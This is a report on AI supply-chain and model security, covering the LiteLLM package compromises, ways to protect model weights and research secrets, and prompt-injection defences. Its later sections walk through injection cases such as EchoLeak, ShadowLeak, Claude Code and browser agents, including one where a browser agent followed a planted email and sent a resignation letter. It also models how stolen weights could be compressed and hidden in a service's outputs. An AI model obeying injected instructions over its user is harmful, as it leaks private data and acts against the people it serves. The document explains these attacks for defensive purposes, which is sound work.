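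Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says at least two hours. lilMONSTER (2026), a security firm summarising PyPI's report, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI blocked the packages itself, so its figure is probably the best if the summary is accurate. The summary also counts more than 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM and Telnyx, another package the group attacked. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) gives an unconfirmed estimate of around 500,000 stolen credentials.

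LiteLLM's hosted service and official container image were unaffected because neither used the malicious packages. The company advertised two security certificates at the time. A later section covers how much assurance such certificates provide.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated its build steps and tightened its checks. The first release from the new process came out on 30 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The October attacker got in through a different weakness, a leaked key to another system.

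On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub page. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. Removing a key from a public page does not disable copies that others have already made.

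On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. LiteLLM had given the agents a GitHub token so they could propose code changes, and the token belonged to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. It let the attacker change any of the company's code repositories without passing GitHub's second identity check. That evening the attacker ran programs in LiteLLM's build system to collect more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker deleted the records of those runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

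On 21 October, the attacker prepared a release. LiteLLM's release program takes its code from a repository called BerriAI/litellm, and the attacker tried to switch it to a lookalike called Berri-AI/litellm. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker overrode them with the owner's token. Normally, an engineer starts each release, and a special account that works only from a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

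Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, which was 4:40 a.m. for LiteLLM's staff. A researcher at the company Upwind reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. So the package was available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the images for about two and a half hours. The news site The Record rounds the first figure to about two hours.

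*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, The Record, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims may be much lower, because one company's automated builds can download the same package many times. The malware again ran whenever Python started. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such logins to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

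### Which controls would have helped

For each failure in the two attacks, there was an ordinary control that would have stopped or shortened the attack.

| Failure | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| March: LiteLLM had not fixed the scanner's version | Choose the exact code by its hash | The build would have kept using a clean scanner |
| March: all build steps shared one environment | Run each step separately | The scanner could not have read the publishing credentials |
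| March: the publishing credentials were long-lived | Issue a short-lived credential for each release | A stolen credential would soon have stopped working |
| October: nobody revoked the exposed key | Revoke it and test that it no longer works | The key would have been useless from May |
| October: the agents held the owner's token | Give them an account that can only propose changes | The attacker could not have overridden the approval rules |
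| October: any two engineers could make a release | Keep the approval device in the office | The attacker would have had to remove this rule too |
| October: nobody reacted to the overridden rules | Alert someone on duty when a protection changes | Staff would have had at least half an hour before the release |
| October: few people could remove the images | Keep someone with access on call | The images could have come down up to an hour earlier |

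Some of these controls are more valuable than others. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed the approval rule without LiteLLM. Keeping the office device would therefore have made the attack easier to notice but might not have stopped it. Revoking the key or limiting the agents' access would have stopped it much earlier.

### A procedure for outside software and models

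The first step is an inventory of every package, including those that other packages install, along with build tools, scanners, container images, models and plug-ins. Each entry needs a version, a source and a person who will act on warnings. The inventory has to cover everything installed on each computer, not just what the company's programs use, because two of the three malicious LiteLLM versions ran whenever Python started. It should also record which credentials each tool can reach.

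The next step is to pin each item to an exact version, so that it changes only when someone decides to update it. The safest pin is a hash, because the installer then rejects any file that doesn't match it. A version tag is weaker, as the Trivy attack showed. Hugging Face lets developers pin a model to an exact revision, but doesn't do so by default.

Updates should then wait for a set period. A one-day delay would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM releases, which, by every published figure, were blocked or removed within three hours. But a delay only works if someone else finds the problem in the meantime, and it also holds back security fixes. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw that let attackers insert commands into its database, and a user who stayed on an old version after the March attack could have been left with that flaw. Urgent security fixes therefore need a faster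 route, with a person checking each one. LiteLLM now gives some users fixes for its most severe flaws before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack.

Before installing anything, the project should check its hash and, if there is one, its signature, which shows who issued the file. The attackers in March published with stolen credentials, so a signature would have helped if LiteLLM had already been signing its releases. Signatures did not help in October because, as LiteLLM acknowledges, its own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Since November LiteLLM has used keyless signing, which leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release process can still get a valid signature.

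After March, LiteLLM (2026) also began adding build provenance, a signed record of how a release was made. Such a record could have revealed the switch to the lookalike repository only if it named the repository and the user noticed the extra hyphen. An automatic check against the correct name would be more reliable than a manual one.

Projects that publish software should use short-lived credentials. PyPI's Trusted Publishing service gives the build system a temporary credential for each release. Telnyx adopted it after the March attack, according to Akamai (2026). Short-lived credentials protect against a thief who copies one and uses it later, but not against someone who can start the release process.

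Builds should be isolated from one another. After March, LiteLLM planned separate environments for two kinds of tests, for security scans, and for publishing. A scanner needs access to the code but not to publishing credentials. The same principle applies to an unfamiliar model in pickle format. A developer can open it on a machine with no credentials or network access, convert it to SafeTensors there, and copy only the converted file into the project.

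The last step is to revoke any exposed credential. A company should treat it as stolen, cancel it before tidying up the public page, and then try to log in with it to check that it no longer works. In May, LiteLLM would have learned from that test that the key still worked. Users who installed a malicious version have to do the same with every credential their computer could reach, because uninstalling the package does not recover what it has already sent.

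A small firm such as the furniture shop in the first section doesn't need to do all of this at once. It can pin its packages, set a delay and revoke leaked keys with little effort. Isolated builds take more work and matter most to firms that publish software for others.

### What scanners and bills of materials miss

Scanners look for known flaws and suspicious patterns, so a newly published malicious package can pass. Attackers can also disguise harmful instructions in a pickle file. In their study of flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues cite researchers who got such files past existing scanners, and others who found attacks in a model's configuration files when the model file itself was harmless. A scan for unsafe code reveals little about behaviour that a model has learned. False alarms make real warnings easier to dismiss, and in the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected,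 developers complained of scanners that flagged harmless model files. Attackers can also get in through the scanner itself, as happened to LiteLLM in March.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, with their versions. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Once someone discovers that a release is malicious, a company can use the list to find every affected product quickly. Until then, the list gives no warning. For example, at noon UTC on 21 October, an accurate bill of materials for a newly built product could have included LiteLLM 1.107.0 with the correct hash and a valid signature. A list of the finished product's components may also leave out the tools used to build the product, such as Trivy.

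Records for models are less complete. Hugging Face's record of a model's ancestry depends largely on what the uploader declares. Most descendants of the flagged sentiment classifier had not been scanned. Programmers who use ordinary packages can get automatic warnings about versions with known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so a warning about one model may never reach people who use its descendants.

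People have sometimes caught attacks that the tools missed. When attackers hid cryptocurrency-mining software in packages from Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition models, developers noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the public source code. Others found the mining software running in their own applications. A company can also limit the damage from an attack it has not detected by letting its build computers connect only to a short list of approved addresses. This makes it much harder for malware to send out any credentials it steals.

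## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

Attackers can also steal from the AI pipeline, and the most valuable thing to take is a finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. To use the model, they need only computers to run it and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they may be able to infer from the weights. Running it is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

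The thief also escapes the developer's control. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans work only on its own servers, and the thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the rest of a developer's work. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, and much training data is public. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read the file because they can work through an interface that returns only the model's answers.

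### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. These include software flaws, stolen passwords, break-ins, tampered hardware, and bribed or threatened staff. The researchers included most of them because they found a real attack that had used them. They included others because most of the experts who commented expected to see them soon, or because several experts said they had happened in secret.

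The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes according to their resources, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
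| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 should be likely to stop most attacks of the class its level covers. For SL5, RAND asks only that the defences could plausibly do so. The levels are informed judgements, based on scores that are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes. They still give companies and governments a common vocabulary, which AI developers now use in their security promises. A later section compares those promises with the evidence.

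### How to keep the file from leaving

The cheapest control is to keep fewer copies, because each copy gives an attacker another place to break in. Selling access to a model makes this harder. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that during training the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once access is on sale, identical copies sit for long periods on rented machines in data centres the developer doesn't control.

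Next, the developer limits who can read the file. Few employees need to, and the developer can require two people to approve any operation on the weights. This rule works only if the system can verify that two people took part. In October, LiteLLM's attacker satisfied a two-engineer rule by using two stolen tokens. A stronger version splits the decryption key between two people, so that neither part works alone.

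Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip can only calculate with them once they are decrypted. Confidential computing partly closes this gap by sealing off part of a processor so that even the machine's owner can't look inside, and by encrypting data on its way to the accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Researchers had earlier reconstructed a neural network exactly by eavesdropping on the unprotected link between a server's main processor and its accelerator. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Someone who physically probes the chip could therefore read them. Confidential computing also adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20%, and every connected component has to support it, so most services run without it.

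Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, which scatters a model's weights around the accelerator's memory so that a raw copy is jumbled. They aim to make theft harder but do not promise secrecy. An attacker who takes over the server's operating system can locate the pieces and put them back in order.

Another approach ties the weights to approved hardware, so that a stolen file is useless elsewhere. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such scheme from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so OPAQUE has yet to show that the scheme works in practice.

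### A limit on outgoing traffic

The size of the weights file also helps the defender, because a larger file takes longer to copy out undetected. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. An attacker who has broken into the server and can send out 100 gigabytes a day without anyone noticing needs 20 days to copy it. If the attacker first compresses the file 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes, copying it takes 1.25 days. A security team that reviews its traffic once a week would have two or three chances to catch the 20-day theft, but would probably miss the faster one until it was over.

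By the same arithmetic, stealing the full file would take a year if the developer limited outgoing traffic to about 5.5 gigabytes a day. Stealing the compressed file would take only 23 days at that limit. To make that theft take a year, the developer would need a limit of about 340 megabytes a day.

The limit of 340 megabytes a day might be enough for a research system, but it is too low for a popular public service. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, the limit would serve about 11,000 users. A service with 100 million users sends out 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model in the example, so a thief can hide the weights in that output.

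Brown and colleagues modelled this kind of theft. Their attacker has already reached the unencrypted weights and has to smuggle them out inside the answers to accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days required is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any one day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

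The table applies the formula to a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. For the attacker, it uses 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of 10%, the highest values that Brown and colleagues consider realistic. It also uses their assumption that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. The figures in brackets are the attacker's chance of success.

| What each account receives per day | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
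|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.4 hours (over 99.9%) |

The type of output a service sends matters as much as compression does. Sending each account one image a day speeds up the theft about 50-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model's servers separate from the machines that produce images and speech, and strictly limiting the traffic between them.

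Better monitoring helps most when the theft is slow. If the daily chance of detection rises from 0.1% to 1%, the attacker's chance of success in the compressed text-only case falls from 83% to 15%, but with one image a day it only drops to 96%. The model is simplified in the attacker's favour. It keeps the daily chance of detection the same however much the attacker sends, and it leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which the defender might notice.

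### How far weights can shrink

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually up to fourfold, and the compressed version has to work quickly without repair. A thief can accept a file that doesn't work until someone repairs it, and Brown and colleagues took advantage of this. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared list, so the file only had to store the entry's number. They did the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. After decompression, they trained the model further to repair the damage.

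This worked well with Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original uses 16 bits per parameter and scored 56.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The repaired model, at 1.15 bits per parameter, scored 54.9%. The repair took one billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of what Alibaba used to train the model. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

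Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger Qwen2-7B lost much more, falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at roughly fivefold compression and to 48.5% at ten- to elevenfold. An existing method did equally well at fivefold. Qwen2-7B's repair used only a twentieth as much text, which may explain some of the loss. With fivefold compression, the theft in the earlier example would take about four days instead of 1.25.

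No one has shown how well such compression works on a leading model. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that 160-fold compression might work for Meta's Llama-3-70B. However, they measured only how far that model's compressed weights differed from the originals, not whether it could still answer questions. They also did not achieve the 32-fold compression in the table without a clear loss. Developers should still plan for at least several-fold compression, since ordinary methods already achieve it.

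They also tested three defences:

- Making the weights harder to compress. Extra training that penalised regular patterns raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
- Changing the weights regularly in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a mathematical way to bring the pieces back into a common form, and cheaply recovered one layer of a model. Recovering a whole model was much harder.
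- Hiding a watermark in the weights that records when and where the copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the full record survived further training.

Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising of the three because it is effective and requires few resources. But it can only help trace a theft afterwards, and they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

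### The SL5 standard

Developers' current best practices do not reach SL5, according to SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force is a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and security specialists. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and sets out 43 controls as an overlay on NIST's general catalogue. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most others for later versions.

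The design centres on "weight enclaves", closed networks for the systems that work directly with the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code runs there, so staff can't try out new code inside an enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software. Data too large to send within that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Each enclave occupies a single site and sits inside a wider research network that has no connection to the outside world.

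This design is for a developer's internal work, with no public access. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, and that therefore earns more from using them internally than from selling access. A company that also wants to sell access to the same model would have to run copies outside the protected network. Because of the drives, developers who now spread one training run over several sites might also have to stop doing so.

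Planning starts with the buildings because they are hard to change later. The standard borrows from the American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The protected areas have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors. They also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals from which a well-equipped spy can recover data. The racks that hold the models must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks outside classified sites. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff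 and suppliers to separate work.

Getting suitable chips takes just as long. The standard calls for accelerators that block the server's main processor from reading their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a chip's design, so developers must ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the main processor, and that commercial chip makers do not try to defend against physical attacks.

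Staff with access to the weights would have a background check modelled on the US government's, and two authorised people would have to be present in the protected areas at all times. But private companies can't search government records the way official investigators can, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely they monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop the most capable states and suggest that governments may have to help.

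The draft also doesn't give a figure for the traffic limit, and its designers are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest attackers. It lets a company's own security chief certify the company's buildings, but the task force asks whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance. The draft is therefore more useful as a shopping list for items with long delivery times than as a test a developer could pass.

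### Research secrets

A developer's ideas can be worth as much as its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, advances of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned a year's worth of them could do nearly three times as much with the same computers.

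Weights files are harder to steal because they are large, but a new training method can be described in a paragraph. Even the strictest traffic limit in the example above, 340 megabytes a day, would let that paragraph through thousands of times over. A developer also can't keep ideas in one place, since they exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them. An employee can accidentally reveal one over dinner or in a conference talk.

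Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways ideas can leak. The experts they consulted rated spying through human contacts and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method and few computers hold it. This can seriously hinder a research organisation, because researchers make progress by discussing each other's work.

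The framework has five levels for ideas, parallel to the five for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules on who may see what, a programme to detect insider threats, and separated networks, all of which a normal company can manage. The fourth and fifth may restrict researchers' travel and communication. A developer can choose different levels for the two, for example the fourth for its weights and the second for its ideas. But it can't protect its ideas while neglecting its weights, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

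### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Developers often do this with their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it to someone else's model in breach of the terms of use.

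Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, someone who copies it by distillation still has to build and train a model of their own, and Brown and colleagues note that the result usually performs much worse than the original. But none of the controls described so far prevents distillation, because it relies on answers the model gives in normal use. Records of a model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful to a copier because they show how the model reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

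Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese users by going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

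Outsiders can't check much of this. The agencies list which models each company copied and for which skills, but provide no account records or prompts to support this. Some details also conflict. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Later updates to the DeepSeek models might explain some of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published for anyone to use.

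The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, and infer this from its scale and sophistication. Scale alone is weak support, since seven billion tokens would be only 0.1% of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2. But a small amount of well-chosen fine-tuning data can change a model a great deal, so the volume doesn't show how much the companies gained. The American developers who made the accusations have their own interests, since they compete with the companies they named. Their separate accusations make it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but not that it explains the Chinese models' success.

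The agencies recommend watching for signs of copying, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing this information between developers, cloud companies and resellers. They also advise subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. An honest customer suspected by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that models built by distillation may not keep up as these defences improve.

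### What is known about actual thefts

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 countries, found no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. The accusations against the Chinese companies concern distillation, which does not involve taking the weights.

Weights have also leaked through people whom the developer trusted with access. RAND counted one certain and one arguable leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Limits on the developer's own network traffic would not have stopped either leak.

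The lack of confirmed model thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim who does notice may prefer to keep quiet. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to use it in secret. Even the malicious LiteLLM release in March was discovered only because the attackers made a programming mistake. For research secrets, there is at least a criminal case. According to Axios, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to two Chinese companies.

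### When the developer publishes the weights

Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them, and RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies after that. RAND advises developers to decide whether to publish based on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. A model due for publication needs the same protection as any other until its release, because the developer may still find a danger in testing and decide to keep it private.

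After a developer publishes a model's weights, the signing keys and accounts it uses to vouch for the file are still worth protecting, as are its private training data, unpublished research and next model. If a company fine-tunes a public model on its customers' records, the new weights may reveal some of those records, so they need protection even though anyone can download the original.

One developer can also undo another's secrecy by publishing its own model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Chinese developers have embraced open weights. Several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models, so abilities copied from a closed American model could end up in a file that anyone can download and retrain, even if nobody steals the original weights.

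## Building applications that withstand prompt injection

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, the model still has to read text from strangers. An assistant that summarises web pages, answers email or fixes software reads whatever people write in those pages, messages and bug reports. Any of these people can attempt a prompt injection by including an instruction for the model. To target an email assistant, an attacker may need only the victim's email address.

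### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

An application usually gives its model one long block of text containing the system prompt, the user's request and any documents the application has fetched. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as the same kind of tokens, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

Databases have a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. If the program pastes whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language of most databases, the visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The command is fixed before the gap is filled, so the database treats anything in the gap as a name to look up, even if it is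 SQL.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025, that this remedy does not carry over to language models. A database handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, and any earlier token can affect the prediction. A developer can put tags around an email and tell the model to treat the contents as data, but the model processes the tags and that instruction as text, just as it does the email. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate may get an interview by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application.

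David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model and should instead reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. This argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a better design in the future.

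Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the person using the application types something to make the model break its developer's rules. In indirect injection, a third party puts the instruction in a web page, email or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by third parties. The furniture shop in the first section mainly faced direct injection, and it could protect itself by giving the assistant access to only the logged-in customer's orders. That measure does little against indirect injection, because the logged-in user is the victim and the assistant legitimately has access to that user's data.

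### A mail assistant with three abilities

Suppose an accountant called Maria uses an assistant that can search her private mail, open new messages from anyone, and send email. A stranger sends her a message with instructions to find her clients' tax returns and forward them. When Maria asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the message, follows the instructions and sends the returns, but Maria sees only the summary.

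The theft depends on all three abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule, partly inspired by what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
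- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Each way of applying the rule has a drawback for Maria.

| Ability removed | How the developer removes it | Why the theft fails | What Maria loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening outside messages | The assistant sees only mail from approved senders | The stranger's text never reaches the model | Help with new clients, who are strangers at first |
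| Reading private mail | The assistant works in a separate mailbox without client records | It has no tax returns to send | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence |
| Sending freely | The assistant writes only to approved addresses, or Maria checks each draft | The returns cannot reach the stranger | Time, and automatic replies while she is away |

Each option also leaves some risk. An approved client may forward a hostile message, or an attacker may take over the client's account. An assistant that writes from Maria's address can still send scams to her contacts without access to her old mail, so the developer has to treat the address as sensitive. An assistant that can't send anything can still give Maria a false summary. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent such lesser harms.

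Maria will probably prefer to restrict sending, because this keeps most of the assistant's usefulness. If it drafts 30 replies a day and each takes her 20 seconds to check, approvals take ten minutes a day. Checking only replies to people she has never written to before, perhaps five a day, takes less than two minutes, and she is more likely to read five drafts properly than 30. The drawback is that an attacker who controls a client's account could receive mail without her approval.

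An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Maria's assistant could likewise research a new client on the web, then go offline before reading her files. The loss has to be permanent because any hostile text from the web is still in the material the model is using.

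The rule is harder to apply to an agent that runs in the background, where no one is available to approve its actions. Even when someone is available, Meta warns that users may confirm without reading. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Meta therefore presents it as a supplement to least privilege and layered defence.

### EchoLeak and the cases of 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential material by sending an employee one email (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The employee didn't have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email. The leaked material could include any email or file that Copilot could read for that employee.

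Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it as 7.5.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but it had the third ability in Meta's rule because its answers could cause data to leave the company. A developer therefore has to count every route by which data can leave, including any in the program that displays the model's answers. Microsoft had installed a filter for injected instructions and a limit on outside links, but the researchers got past both. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches also introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in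 some settings. This defence is in the first row of Maria's table and has the same drawback, since Copilot may then miss relevant information.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

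In 2026, researchers showed that coding agents and browsers had the same weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had recently made its "auto mode" the default and was relying on it heavily to protect users from prompt injection. In August, the security blog Embrace The Red showed that asking Claude Code to summarise a web page could let the page's author run code on the user's machine. Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports that the attack worked in 60% to 80% of attempts, although an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had recorded no successes. A later section explains how tests of the same product can produce such different results.

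Browser agents weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent can read both sites because it acts for the user, who may be logged in to both. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In four, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site (Darinor, *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*, 2026). In June, the company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to leak credentials (Mascellino, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, 2026).

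Researchers found all of these flaws, which shows what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen. However, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

### Training, filters and confirmation

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that arrive in documents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a second model to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, sees how a simulated copy of the agent reasons and acts in response, and revises the attack before making a final attempt. In one case, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed instructions in the email and sent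 the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist this type of attack and released the new version to all Atlas users.

Such training helps. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), a standard set of 935 injected instructions almost never worked, even on an agent whose only defence was the model's own training. But developers can only train on attacks that someone has found, and more examples do not always help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

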